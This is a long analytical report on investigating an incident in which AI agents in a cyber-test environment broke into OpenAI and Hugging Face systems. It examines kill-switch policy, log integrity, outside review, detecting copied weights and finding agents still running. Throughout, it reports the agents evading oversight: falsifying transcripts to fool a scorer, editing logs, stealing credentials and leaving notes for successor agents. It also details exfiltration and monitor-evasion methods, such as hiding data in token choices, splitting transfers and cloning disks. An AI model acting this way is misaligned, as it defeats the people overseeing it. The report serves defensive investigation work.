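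General response plans divide the authority in similar ways. CoSAI makes an incident commander accountable for taking a model offline, while engineers carry it out and lawyers advise. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, published in October 2026 by NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, is voluntary guidance for developers of what the Trump administration calls "super intelligence". It advises them to set responses to defined scenarios in advance and enforce them automatically. It also covers near-misses, so developers need not wait for proof of harm before acting. The agencies want shutdown policies for monitors that fail or are tampered with, and say a run should resume only if senior leadership is satisfied with the risk. Letting junior staff stop a run but only leaders restart it makes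 sense because a mistaken restart can do far more harm than a mistaken pause.

Congress is considering the AI Kill Switch Act, under which companies that build the most powerful systems would need a way to halt them. The bill was introduced two days after OpenAI disclosed its role. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* points out that shutting down a model in commercial use could disrupt critical services, and that it is unclear whether the vendor or the customer should give the order.

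Whoever has the authority to order a stop also needs to know that the order will work. Homeland Security News Wire's *AI Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* proposes stand-down drills, in which an organisation tells its agents to stop and then checks that they have lost all access and are doing nothing. It recommends that the drills include agents working as a team, because tests of single agents can miss what a group can do.

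## Can the records and the investigators be trusted?

Once the runs have stopped, investigators work mostly from logs, and an agent that controlled a machine may have changed the logs on it. The July agents had a strong reason to try, because they wanted their transcripts to look honest to ExploitGym's scorer. Wijk and colleagues found that at least 20% of the agents in their data expressed a clear interest in tampering with their own transcripts. Some looser counts, which also included other ways of tampering with the scorer, were about 50%.

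### Which records could an agent change?

An agent can most easily alter logs stored on a machine it controls. The July agents commonly edited or deleted the logs they could reach in their sandboxes. This did not affect the transcripts that the outside reviewers later read, because OpenAI recorded those through a different mechanism. The agents usually understood this. One reasoned that the log it could modify was "Not source of truth".

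Storing the transcript on a separate system protects it from later editing, but its contents may have been false from the start. The transcript lists each command and the result returned by the machine that ran it. If the agent controls that machine, it can falsify the result before it reaches the transcript.

The same problem affects even the best-protected logs, whose entries are immediately copied to a separate system where nobody can change or delete them. Investigators can rely on entries that arrived there before the agent took over the machine. For later entries, they need a second source outside the agent's control, such as traffic records from network equipment the agent never reached.

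The message board was easier to alter than the transcripts because it sat inside the software store, which agents had broken into. OpenAI copied the board for the reviewers on 20 July, a day after agents had gained control of the cluster running the store. The reviewers saw agents try to edit or delete messages, but none succeeded. They think significant changes are unlikely, partly because the agents had little reason to make them. But they had no transcripts from the 19 July attack to check. The board may also have been open to tampering for more than a day, since agents first forged an administrator credential for the rebuilt store on 13 July.

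Attackers can also target monitoring tools. The secrets that agents read on 19 July included credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. OpenAI does not say what these credentials allowed or whether the agents used them, but in some tools, such credentials could let someone submit false data. The alert that started OpenAI's response is not in doubt, because it came more than two and a half hours before the theft. But investigators should use another source to check what the tool reported after the theft and before its credentials were replaced.

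In October 2026 METR argued that developers should treat observability tools, which record what their systems are doing, as security-critical infrastructure. Among other things, that would mean keeping the tools' credentials out of any store that a research machine can reach. OpenAI is adding more sensors to its machines, decoys that set off an alarm when an agent touches them, and automated tests of whether its controls still work.

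### The falsified transcripts

Agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated, always on a small scale. In a shorter summary, they describe the cases they found as easy-to-notice tests. They counted at least 96 cases, but the true number is probably somewhat higher because their search missed several they knew about, including one by the agent that started the main message board.

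The reviewers also looked for subtler or more extensive falsification and found none. They concede that a good enough forgery might leave no evidence. But they point out that the gap between a crude test and such a forgery is large, and they would expect to have seen some attempts in between. This argument is reasonable for methods that agents developed together and shared on the board, but weaker for an agent that worked alone and told nobody.

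OpenAI's report says that no observed attempt affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see, which seems to contradict the 7% finding. Both could be true if OpenAI means only that no agent altered a log after OpenAI had stored it. The reviewers found no successful edits of that kind either, at least up to 13 July. Both could also be true if OpenAI's monitors read a different record that the false results never entered.

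But the reviewers guessed that if OpenAI had used a model to check for cheating, that model would have read the same kind of transcript they had. If they are right, false results did enter a log of the kind that graders see, and OpenAI's statement is too broad. OpenAI probably knew about the finding, because it had commented on drafts of the review before publishing its own report, so the narrower meaning of its statement is more plausible. OpenAI should still say which logs its monitors read. Either way, a transcript can be complete and unedited and still contain false results.

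The agents' private reasoning was a useful check because many agents wrote openly in it about what they were falsifying. The reviewers searched for agents that manipulated their reasoning to fool the scorer and found none. They aren't sure why the agents seemed to think the scorer would ignore their reasoning. One possible explanation is that OpenAI tries to avoid training on that reasoning, so the agents never learned to consider who might read it. An agent that expected investigators to read its reasoning would have a motive to disguise its reasoning too.

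### Comparing records to find gaps

Investigators can tell when evidence is missing by comparing different systems' records of the same events. The reviewers took random messages from the board and searched the transcripts for the action that posted each one. If they couldn't find that action, some transcripts were probably missing.

OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. The reviewers tested this set with a sample of 15 messages about the Hugging Face attack and could trace only three to an author. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages and concluded that the set held roughly 30% of the relevant activity. Without this check, the reviewers might have based their account of the whole attack on that fraction.

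OpenAI then supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which were already in the first set. This time it selected them with a simple search for any ExploitGym agent that had come into contact with the main board. In a new sample of 100 messages, the reviewers found both the author and the exact action for 93, and an author or likely author for six more. They estimate that the agents in the combined set produced well over 95% of the board's traffic, but that the transcripts capture only a little over 90% of it.

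Much of the remaining gap seems to have ordinary causes. Some transcripts stop early, and sandbox resets wiped parts of others. One agent posted two of the sampled messages during a period that a reset later erased from both its transcript and its memory. The agent then found messages on the board that it did not remember sending. Those messages survived only because the board was on a different system from the transcript.

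This test can't detect an agent that never posted on the board. Agents also exchanged files through outside services and Hugging Face datasets, although the reviewers believe this was a small share of the agents' communication. OpenAI supplied both the board and the transcripts, so the reviewers could miss a gap that affected both.

Records from another organisation are stronger evidence. For example, Hugging Face reported cutting off the agents on 13 July, and the reviewers could see in OpenAI's transcripts that the agents lost access then. Neither company could have produced that match by altering only its own logs.

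Comparisons like these depend on accurate times. OpenAI's transcripts had no times for individual actions, so the reviewers estimated them from moments when an agent had looked up the time. They then asked OpenAI for the exact times of 20 actions, and their estimates were within a few minutes. In a larger test of their own, 99.8% of estimates were within five minutes, but the worst was about nine hours off. An error that large could make a theft appear to come before the break-in that made it possible.

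### Using AI to investigate AI

The three reviewers could not have read all the evidence themselves in six days, because many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process. They therefore gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had joined the attack. These agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. The reviewers tried to check it by hand but had to accept much of it on trust.

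Some of the errors were ordinary. One analysis agent overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a figure, and the reviewers did not notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. An early search for deception missed the falsified transcripts, which the reviewers found only through follow-up work on their last visit. The reviewers ran twelve searches across the full set but did not have time to use much of the output from three, including the search for attempts to evade security checks.

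GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. In one case, an attacking agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, with a harmless-sounding description, and the analysis agent failed to make clear that this was deceptive. When the reviewers asked another analysis agent to look again, it suggested that the first might have overstated how serious the behaviour was, because other agents on the message board had approved the change.

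The reviewers saw no case in which GPT-5.6 Sol lied to them, but they could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them. The model had already cooperated with other agents in activity it knew was unwanted. The reviewers also worried that reading about that cooperation might make the model more likely to do it again.

This uncertainty matters most for the finding that agents rarely reasoned about hiding from humans. The reviewers based that finding largely on searches by GPT-5.6 Sol, and a model protecting the attackers would have reported the same thing. OpenAI's researchers had a similar impression, and their monitoring for severe deception had found nothing notable, but that monitoring was unfinished when they described it.

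Hugging Face's investigators used a model unrelated to the one that attacked them, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, but this was partly luck. They didn't yet know whose model had attacked them, and chose GLM-5.2 because of commercial models' filters and because they needed to keep stolen credentials in-house.

Similar filters kept the reviewers at OpenAI from doing their work properly until OpenAI gave them a version of GPT-5.6 Sol with its cybersecurity filters off. Most attack victims have no such access. Diana Kelley, the security chief at Noma Security, said in SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* (2026) that no leading AI provider offered legitimate responders a verified way around its filters.

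Even an unrelated model may share some of the suspect's blind spots, because different developers train their models on much of the same text. Investigators can get more from two unrelated models by having both read the same transcripts and then checking the passages where the two models disagree.

People should also read a random sample of the evidence, including passages that the models marked as harmless. Otherwise, they will see only what the models select. The reviewers read some randomly chosen passages, but analysis agents had picked most of the transcript excerpts they read.

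An investigator can estimate how much a search misses by planting known examples of misbehaviour in copies of clean transcripts and mixing them in with the rest. If the model doing the search finds 16 of 20 planted examples, it is probably missing about a fifth of similar real cases. The planted examples have to be as subtle as the behaviour that worries the investigator, and the model must not be able to recognise them as tests. The reviewers knew their search had missed some falsified transcripts, and with such a test they could have estimated how many.

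### How independent was the outside review?

On 29 July, OpenAI and the reviewers agreed on seven questions. Six resembled questions METR had already proposed for such investigations. OpenAI asked for the seventh, which was whether ExploitGym had contributed to the behaviour. The questions did not cover whether the incident was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behaviour.

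OpenAI planned for the reviewers to spend two days on site but extended this to six, over three visits, as they found gaps in the data they had. On 3 August the reviewers asked for a much broader set of records but offered to go ahead without it if they could describe what was missing. OpenAI chose to go ahead without it, saying the full set would take substantial time to assemble. It provided most of the requested records less than two weeks later, after its own test had confirmed how incomplete the earlier transcripts were.

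OpenAI also used its right to remove non-public information. The reviewers' private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed them to publish only 30 word for word. It removed some details of how the research model was trained and used, and it gave feedback on the text's emphasis and tone. METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at about $400,000.

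These terms still gave the reviewers more freedom than METR had accepted in an earlier review for OpenAI, which covered the safety tests for the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. METR (2025) disclosed that a nondisclosure agreement required it to submit the text of that review to OpenAI for "review and approval". In 2026 the reviewers could describe their terms and flag important removals.

Critics argued that nobody should call the August review independent. OpenAI had chosen the dates and supplied the evidence, and it could remove material or decline to invite the reviewers back if it disliked what they wrote. Some of these critics praised the reviewers' work and blamed OpenAI for the terms. They wanted reviewers to have the kind of access and editorial freedom that the National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates air crashes in the United States.

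The reviewers had addressed part of this problem in their review. They wrote that they knew their work might discourage AI developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this had affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They still stood by their substantive conclusions and praised OpenAI for being forthcoming.

That admission supports the critics' point about incentives. But the reviewers also published findings that were awkward for OpenAI, including the falsified transcripts and the poor coverage of the first data they received. Their account is good evidence of what was in the records they saw, but much weaker evidence that they saw everything that mattered, because OpenAI controlled the search for those records.

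On 28 July, the day before it reached the agreement, METR had set out the access it considered adequate. It wanted independent researchers to lead investigations of the most serious incidents, or at least to review them in depth. The table compares this proposal, as reported in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, with the access the reviewers got.

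| Access METR proposed | Access in the August review |
|---|---|
| Run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol only; OpenAI had locked away the research model |
| Read complete transcripts or use the original test environments | About 1,300 transcripts, many with parts missing |
| Interview staff | Conversations in some depth with nine researchers |
| Search training data for similar incidents | Outside the agreed questions |
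| Remove parts of the training data to test their influence | Outside the agreed questions |

METR acknowledged that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggested that a narrower one could give the public basic facts sooner. The August review was the narrower kind. A full investigation under a voluntary arrangement would require the developer to keep granting access even as the findings became more damaging. Some critics therefore want a law that requires outside investigation of any incident above a set level of severity.

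## How can a company tell whether model weights were copied out?

To steal a model, an attacker has to read a copy of its weights and then move a very large amount of data off the network. Investigators look for evidence of both. They list every copy, then work out which logins could read each one and which of those the attacker had. Next they examine what the attacker read, what left the network and what is in any outside storage it used. If they can show the attacker never had access to any copy, they can stop there. Usually the records have gaps, so they need to do all of these checks.

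### Following the files

A company usually has more than one copy of a model. Training jobs save checkpoints, researchers copy them into working folders, and every server that runs the model loads the weights into memory. Investigators also have to include backups and smaller versions of the model. A check of who had read the research model's weights would probably have missed the checkpoint that OpenAI found on 29 July if the check had finished before that day.

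An agent normally can't access its own weights. The model runs on one set of servers, and the commands it writes run in a sandbox somewhere else. To copy the weights, an agent that takes over its sandbox still needs a credential for the storage that holds them or a route to the servers that run the model.

Investigators therefore compare the credentials the attacker held with the list of people and systems that could read the weights. Anthropic requires two people to authorise access to its model weights, so one stolen login should not be enough. But permissions can change during an attack. The credentials that agents obtained on 19 July included tokens for the service that manages identities in OpenAI's cloud, and OpenAI says the agents tested what their access to it allowed. An attacker with enough control over that service could give itself permission to read the weights and remove that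 permission afterwards, so investigators need the history of permission changes as well as the current list.

Storage logs can show which account opened a file and how much it read. But a server reads the whole model every time it starts, so a theft can look like routine work. Investigators have to match each large read to a job that needed the model and a machine that was supposed to run it. If several hundred gigabytes went to a machine with no such job, they have a strong lead.

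An attacker can avoid those logs by copying a whole disk and reading the files from the copy. On 19 July an agent attached a cloned disk from one of OpenAI's worker machines to a program it controlled. OpenAI doesn't say what was on the disk. If a company encrypts its checkpoints, investigators can also use the log of requests for the decryption key to find out who opened them.

Network records usually show where a connection went and how many bytes it carried, even when the contents are encrypted. A sandbox that sends out far more than it receives deserves attention, because most agents download much more than they upload. When agents send data through a shared service, as they did with OpenAI's software store, the traffic appears under the service's name. Investigators then have to match what the service sent out with the requests it received. They also need to check connections that began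 outside the company, such as any made through the public entry points that agents created on 19 July.

The search should go back to the earliest time the attacker could have sent data out, which may be long before the alarm. Agents first used the software store to reach outside addresses on 26 May, almost eight weeks before the alert that led OpenAI to stop the tests.

Finally, investigators examine any outside accounts the agents used. OpenAI found that agents had used four accounts on four services during the Hugging Face attack. They used one to relay and stage data and another to store it, and only read from the other two. Agents had also used a few accounts during other tests. The companies that run these services may be able to list everything an account uploaded, including deleted files.

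Stolen weights are especially hard to find on Hugging Face, because it hosts models and very large weight files are normal there. The agents also had tokens that could upload to 14 accounts. Finding the weights in an outside account would prove they were copied out, but failing to find them is weaker evidence that they weren't, because a thief could have moved the files or used an account that nobody has discovered.

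### How long a theft takes

A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, or eight trillion bits. Copying it out over a connection of 1 gigabit per second takes 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours. At 10 megabits per second, the same transfer takes about 9.3 days. To finish in five days, an attacker would need to average about 18.5 megabits per second.

Model weights are so large that copying them out quickly causes a big spike in outgoing traffic. Copying them slowly takes days, which gives staff more chances to notice and makes the attacker more likely to lose access before finishing. A partial copy is usually much less useful than the whole model.

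The advantage shrinks if the thief doesn't need an exact copy. Rounding each parameter to four bits (half a byte) usually makes the model somewhat less capable but leaves it working. The thief could also take a smaller model that the company trained to imitate the large one (distillation). The table shows how quickly the numbers fall.

| What the attacker takes | Size | Time at 1 gigabit per second | Time at 10 megabits per second | Average speed to finish in five days |
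|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion parameters, 1 byte each | 1 TB | 2.2 hours | 9.3 days | 18.5 megabits per second |
| 1 trillion parameters, 4 bits each | 500 GB | 1.1 hours | 4.6 days | 9.3 megabits per second |
| 100 billion parameters, 4 bits each | 50 GB | 7 minutes | 11 hours | 0.9 megabits per second |
| 20 billion parameters, 4 bits each | 10 GB | 80 seconds | 2.2 hours | 0.2 megabits per second |

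A search for terabyte-sized transfers would miss everything in the last two rows. An attacker who had to train a smaller model first would leave traces inside the company, because training takes computing power, but could skip that step if the company had already made small versions for its own use. Investigators should therefore base their size threshold on the smallest version whose loss would matter.

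An attacker can also split a transfer. If a hundred machines each send 10 megabits per second, the total is 1 gigabit per second, but no single machine looks unusual. Investigators have to add up traffic across machines and destinations as well as look for single large transfers.

### Limiting what can leave

Because model weights are so large, some companies protect them in advance by capping how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. Anthropic announced such limits on 22 May 2025, according to Crouse's *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* (2025). They were among more than 100 security measures it introduced with its Claude Opus 4 model, which were aimed mainly at sophisticated attackers who don't work for a government.

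Anthropic described the limits as "preliminary". Its systems can block unusual traffic that suggests someone is moving weights. The company aims to lower the limits over time until it becomes very difficult to steal a model before anyone notices, even for an attacker who has otherwise broken deep into its systems. It hasn't published the limits in that account, so outsiders can't work out how much time defenders would have to notice a theft. Anthropic says that setting the limits forced it to learn how data moved out of its systems, which also improved its ability to detect and respond to attacks. A company that has done this work will find it much easier to search for signs of theft after an incident, because it already knows what normal traffic looks like.

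A speed limit only delays a theft, so its value depends on how soon somebody reacts. In July, about 11.7 days passed between the agents' return to the internet and OpenAI's first move to stop the tests. A limit of 10 megabits per second would have let through about 1.27 terabytes in that time. Preventing a one-terabyte model from being fully copied out would have required a limit below about 7.9 megabits per second across all routes combined.

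In response to the incident, OpenAI is restricting outbound access from its research clusters to a small set of approved destinations, and it now monitors the remaining connections for unusual volumes and signs of exfiltration. OpenAI doesn't say how much of this monitoring it already had in July. That matters for any search of the July records, because monitoring added in August could not have recorded earlier traffic.

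### Data hidden in a model's answers

A company that sells access to a model can't reduce its outgoing traffic below what its answers need. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, consider a provider that sends out a terabyte of text a day, an average of about 93 megabits per second. An attacker who could fill all of that traffic with stolen data would copy out a one-terabyte model in about a day.

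The attacker could hide the data in the model's answers. A language model often has several reasonable choices for its next token, and the server picks one at random. An attacker who controls the server could instead use the choice to encode data, for example "big" for a 0 and "large" for a 1. The answer still reads normally, and an accomplice posing as a customer can decode it.

Rinberg and colleagues' defence relies on the server generating its random choices from a starting number called a seed. Running the same model with the same prompt and seed should therefore produce the same tokens. The company logs every prompt, answer and seed, and a separate, trusted server reruns a random sample and looks for differences. This is more efficient than generating the answers again, because the trusted server already has the full text and can check every position in one pass. Rinberg and colleagues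 put the gain in throughput at three to five times for short texts.

Even when no one has tampered with a model's output, a rerun doesn't always match it exactly. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the total can change slightly with the order of the additions, and that order depends partly on how many requests a server is handling. When two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model picks. In the experiments, this left the next token uncertain at about 2% of positions. To avoid detection, an attacker has to hide the data within this normal variation.

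To limit how much can fit there, the trusted server estimates the probability that an honest run would produce each token from the logged seed, and checks how highly the model ranked that token before the random draw. In the main test, an unlikely token counted as suspicious if it ranked in about the top eight, and as dangerous if it ranked lower. A choice among eight tokens can carry at most three bits, compared with 17 for a free choice from a vocabulary of about 130,000.

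Rinberg and colleagues ran this on answers to 500 real chat prompts, using four open-weight models with 3 to 30 billion parameters. They calculated the most information any attacker could have sent using tokens the checker would accept, rather than testing particular attacks. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the largest model, this limit was less than 0.5% of the information the answers could otherwise carry. At that rate, the one-day theft would take more than 200 days. A real attacker would probably send less than the limit allows.

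The false-positive rate is less clear. Rinberg and colleagues put it below 10⁻² (1%) in their abstract but at 10⁻²% (0.01%) in their list of contributions. The system judges tokens one at a time, so checking a million honest tokens would produce up to 10,000 false positives at the higher rate and 100 at the lower.

The company can check a random sample of messages instead of all of them. If a day's traffic is one terabyte and the average message is two kilobytes, that is 500 million messages. If 1% of them carried stolen data, a random sample of 100,000 messages, or 0.02% of the total, would include about 1,000 that did. The attacker must not be able to predict which messages the company will check, or it could hide the data in the others.

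This defence assumes that the trusted server and the logs are safe from the attacker, and that the attacker has no other way to get the weights out, such as copying a backup or uploading files from an employee's laptop. It also assumes that the model is behaving as intended and that someone has tampered with the server being checked. Rinberg and colleagues say they offer no defence against a model that reveals its own weights as part of its normal operation. That is a serious exception for a developer investigating its own model. If an agent used its tools to open a file of weights and then wrote pieces of the file into its answers, a rerun with the same input would produce the same answers, so the checker would find no mismatch.

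### Combining weak evidence

A patient attacker can keep the signal in each answer so small that no single answer looks suspicious. Rinberg and colleagues left each company to decide how to combine the evidence across answers. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) proposes a method. Keri Warr, who works at Anthropic, co-wrote both papers.

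Their monitor starts with a score of 1. After each answer, it multiplies the score by a number that depends on whether the answer contained a mismatch that rounding is unlikely to explain. A mismatch is stronger evidence when the winning token was well ahead. If these mismatches keep appearing more often than they do in honest traffic, the score grows, and the monitor raises an alarm when it reaches 200. The chance of a false alarm stays below 1% however long the monitor runs, whereas an ordinary test repeated after every answer would eventually raise one by chance.

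Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested the monitor on simulated streams of 250 recorded answers. When the attacker didn't know the seed, the monitor caught every attack, after a median of 6 to 14 answers depending on the model, and it raised no false alarms on honest traffic. They also tested the 2025 checker, set to sound an alarm at the first dangerous token. The checker missed all of these attacks and raised an alarm on every honest stream. Rinberg and colleagues had not proposed using it that way, but the result shows that their token-by-token labels aren't a usable alarm without a good method for combining them.

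An attacker that knows the seed is much harder to catch, because it can work out where near-ties occur and hide data only there. On Qwen3-32B, the monitor caught a leak of 0.0258 bits per token every time, after a median of 85 answers. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, it never caught a slightly faster leak of 0.0304 bits per token within the 250 answers. Honest runs of that model produced more large mismatches, which made the leak harder to distinguish from normal behavior.

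A leak of 0.0304 bits per token is of little use for stealing a large model. If a provider sends a terabyte of text a day, at about four bytes per token, leaking a one-terabyte model would take nearly three years, even if every answer carried hidden data. But a 256-bit encryption key would need only about 8,400 tokens, or 17 answers of 500 tokens each. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues accept that their method doesn't prevent the theft of small secrets. An attacker could later use a stolen key to decrypt weights obtained by another route.

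The false-alarm guarantee also holds only while traffic resembles the honest sample used to set up the monitor. The company may have to set the monitor up again if it changes its model or server software, or if its customers start asking very different questions. Both groups tested models far smaller than the trillion-parameter example.

Logging may be the most useful part of this work for an investigation after the fact. A company can check answers from before the alarm by rerunning them, but only if it saved the prompts, answers and seeds.

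### What a clean search proves

If investigators find no sign of theft after all of this, their confidence that none occurred should depend on how likely theft was to begin with and how likely they were to find it if it had happened.

If the chance of theft is 10% before the search, and the logs would reveal a theft 80% of the time, then 1,000 such incidents would include 100 thefts, and investigators would miss 20 of them. Assuming no false alarms, searches in the other 900 incidents would also find nothing. Of the 920 searches that found nothing, 20 would have missed a theft, so the chance that a theft occurred despite such a search is 20 out of 920, or about 2%.

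If the logs would reveal only 30% of thefts, investigators would miss 70 of the 100. The chance that weights were stolen is then 70 out of 970, or about 7%. The search has barely changed the estimate, but investigators could still report in the same words that they found no evidence that weights left.

The starting estimate of the chance of theft matters as much as the search's coverage. If the attacker held a credential that could read the weights, and investigators put the chance of theft at 50%, a clean search with 80% coverage would still leave about a 17% chance. A company that finds the attacker had such a credential should be much slower to reassure people.

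Companies can estimate what share of thefts their investigators would detect by sending out harmless files of various sizes by different routes and counting how many the investigators find. The estimate must also account for the possibility that the attacker altered the logs. A second search helps only if it can catch thefts the first one missed. Two searches that each catch 80% of thefts would together miss 4% if their failures were unrelated, but if both rely on the same incomplete log, they may miss nearly the same 20%.

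A single coverage figure can also hide which kind of theft is more likely to have been missed. Suppose the initial 10% consists of an 8% chance that the attacker took the full model and a 2% chance that it took a small version, and that the search would catch 95% of full-size thefts but only 30% of small ones. A clean result again leaves a total chance of about 2%, but the small version now accounts for more than three quarters of it. Further work should then go to whatever the search was worst at finding.

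### What OpenAI has said about July

OpenAI does not say whether the research model's weights left the company, either in its technical report or on its July disclosure page, including the updates of 28 and 29 July. It says the incident did not affect its customers' data or its products, but model weights are neither. On 28 July it said it had "not identified any other activity at the level of severity or scale" of the Hugging Face attack. This is some reassurance, because a known theft of weights would probably have made that statement untrue. But OpenAI was still investigating, and it found the last checkpoint a day after making the statement.

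OpenAI's handling of the weights doesn't show whether they were copied out either, because a careful company would move and lock up the weights of a model that had attacked it whether or not it suspected a theft. OpenAI also says it is tightening access to model weights more generally, partly because of the abilities of its then-upcoming Astra model. Replacing the encryption keys protects the stored files but not a copy already taken.

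Several facts besides the agents' interest in test answers suggest that the weights were not stolen. The research cluster they took over supported the virtual machines in which agents worked, and OpenAI does not say it kept weights there. The transfers whose sizes OpenAI gives are also small. The largest, the 731-megabyte CyberGym file, was a download into OpenAI's environment, and a one-terabyte model is nearly 1,400 times bigger.

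The agents had little time on the last day, which makes a theft then less likely. They read the company's stored secrets on 19 July, and the first shutdowns came that afternoon. To copy out a terabyte in between, they would have needed to send an average of about 770 megabits per second. A transfer of that size should be easy to find in network records, if OpenAI kept them for every route.

The days before are harder to judge because OpenAI's published timeline has no entries between 09:16 on 13 July and 12:03 on 19 July, though OpenAI says agents were attacking its internal networks from 13 to 19 July. A one-terabyte transfer spread over that gap would have needed only about 15 megabits per second. However, the agents could only have copied the weights if they could read them, and OpenAI hasn't published evidence that they could during that time.

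A theft therefore looks unlikely, but outsiders can't use a clean search to lower their estimate of the risk, because OpenAI has not reported one in either document. OpenAI could make the question much easier to judge by saying whether any credential the agents obtained could give access to stored weights. If one could, OpenAI would also need to state the period and routes it searched and the smallest transfer it would have noticed.

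## How can it find a model still running without permission inside?

Even if no weights left the company, a model may be running on the company's machines without permission. An agent could have copied the weights to an internal machine and started a second instance there. That copy needs the company's AI processors, but it can run outside the normal model service (the shared servers that run approved models for staff and agents), so the service's logs won't show it.

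An agent can also keep running without copying any weights. If the program that sends its requests to the model moves to another machine and has a working credential, it can keep using the normal service. That machine can be a cheap computer with no AI processor.

It is also possible that no model is still running. An agent can leave notes, files or a scheduled task (a program that a machine starts at set times), and a later agent can continue the work. Staff may have started that later agent for an unrelated, approved job.

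Stopping the original run may not end any of these. A copy on another machine is a separate process, a program with its own credential doesn't need the run that created it, and notes stay where the agent left them. In July, stopping the agent that started the main message board would have changed little once it had given its research to a successor, which joined about ten hours after the board began. Wijk and colleagues estimate that the successor sent roughly 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. Of 30 agents they picked at random, nine had at some point received work that traced back to the successor.

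The later agent may also run on a different model. OpenAI learned this on 19 July, when a different model used keys that earlier agents had left behind. According to the law firm Steptoe, separate agents in cyber tests at the UK AI Security Institute, most of them with Anthropic's Mythos 5, also left instructions and files in a public GitHub repository for later agents to use.

### Processor use and loaded checkpoints

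A full-size model is hard to hide because it needs so much memory. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, needs at least 13 processors with 80 gigabytes of memory apiece, plus room for working data. At four bits per parameter, it needs at least seven. A 20-billion-parameter version at four bits fits on one processor.

Investigators first find out which processors are busy. They should check the machines, power readings or the cloud provider's bill rather than rely on the scheduler, the program that assigns jobs to machines, because an agent with administrator rights could alter it. They then match each busy processor to a job and ask the job's owner to confirm it.

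Some processor use will remain unexplained, since crashed jobs can keep processors occupied and staff run quick tests without recording them. If a company with 10,000 processors accepts leaving 1% of them unexplained, those 100 could run seven copies of the trillion-parameter model.

This comparison would miss a model hidden inside an approved job. A model running on 13 of a training job's 1,000 processors uses 1.3% of the total, which could pass for normal variation. The comparison would also miss machines that aren't in the inventory. On 19 July agents tested their access to tools for setting up OpenAI's cloud infrastructure, so investigators there had reason to check for rented machines that no employee had ordered.

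Investigators also need a list of the weights loaded on every machine, including machines that seem idle. They can compute a fingerprint for each set of weights, a short number that changes if any of the weights change, and compare it with a register of approved checkpoints. Rounding the weights or training them a little further produces a new fingerprint, so investigators should look into every unknown fingerprint instead of searching only for the suspect model's. The list is unreliable for any machine that an agent controls, because the agent could make the machine report an approved fingerprint.

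A checkpoint can escape notice even when nobody is hiding it. On 29 July, OpenAI shut down one that was still running six days after the reports that its whole model family was down. It had little traffic, so a search that began with the busiest servers would have reached it last. OpenAI doesn't say who was using it or what for, or whether staff found it by continuing to search or by chance. Nothing suggests that anyone had concealed it, and a concealed copy would probably have taken longer to find.

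### Requests to the model service

Neither inventory will reveal an agent that uses the normal service, because the model is approved and its servers are expected to be busy. Investigators have to match each request to a known user or job, then check whether that user or job actually sent it.

Investigators can account for almost all of a service's requests and still miss an agent. If the service handles 10 million requests a day and investigators account for 99.9% of them, 10,000 remain unexplained. An agent that sends a request every ten seconds makes 8,640 a day, so those 10,000 could include every request from one agent running all day.

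Matching fails when an agent has stolen an employee's credential, because its requests appear under the employee's name. Investigators can look for requests made while the employee was away or from a machine the employee had never used, but an agent working from the employee's machine during office hours would pass both checks. Approved agents can also start helper agents. Without a record of which agent started which, investigators may trace a request to someone who never knew the helper existed.

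OpenAI's Control Room should make this easier for research jobs, although a job using a stolen identification number might still get through. OpenAI doesn't say whether any of the 956 secrets that agents read in July gave access to its model service.

### Accounts, scheduled tasks and messages

Investigators list every account, access token and scheduled task created since agents first misused the company's systems, because any of these could restart the work. The first misuse can come long before the alert. OpenAI's timeline puts the first known file that agents wrote to the software store on 20 April, 90 days before the alert of 19 July. A search starting from 7 July, when tests resumed, would have missed the first 11 weeks.

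A list of accounts also misses access that doesn't depend on an account. On 9 July, agents obtained anonymous tokens for the store that were valid for a year. Deleting accounts would not have cancelled these tokens, though they gave no administrator rights and OpenAI later removed the store from that research environment. A list of new scheduled tasks likewise misses a command added to an old task, so investigators also need the edit history.

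Notes are harder to find because agents can leave them anywhere they can write. Posting on the main July board required only the permissions that agents needed to install software packages, so a review of unusual permissions would not have revealed it. Agents in the same tests had set up another board about five hours earlier, which got far less use, so investigators who found one board could easily have missed the other.

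Investigators can start by listing everything that agents wrote in places where their work only required them to read, then search for the same text elsewhere. Satter and Seetharaman reported for Reuters that outside investigators traced agents across websites by matching strings of data on a German wiki to identical strings on other sites. Matching text doesn't work if agents encrypt or reword their messages.

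Searching the company's own storage also misses messages kept elsewhere. After the first outside reports on OpenAI's agents, investigators found signs of activity on other websites before and after the period they had originally described, according to Fortune (2026).

### The notes and monitors that Reuters reported

In late July 2026 Reuters, citing three people familiar with the matter, reported that an OpenAI agent had left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, on how to escape the company's internal constraints. One of the three also described disconnected monitoring systems in earlier tests of the models. It was unclear whether the notes were related to the Hugging Face attack, according to NDTV's *AI Left Notes For Its Future Self To Escape Human Constraints*.

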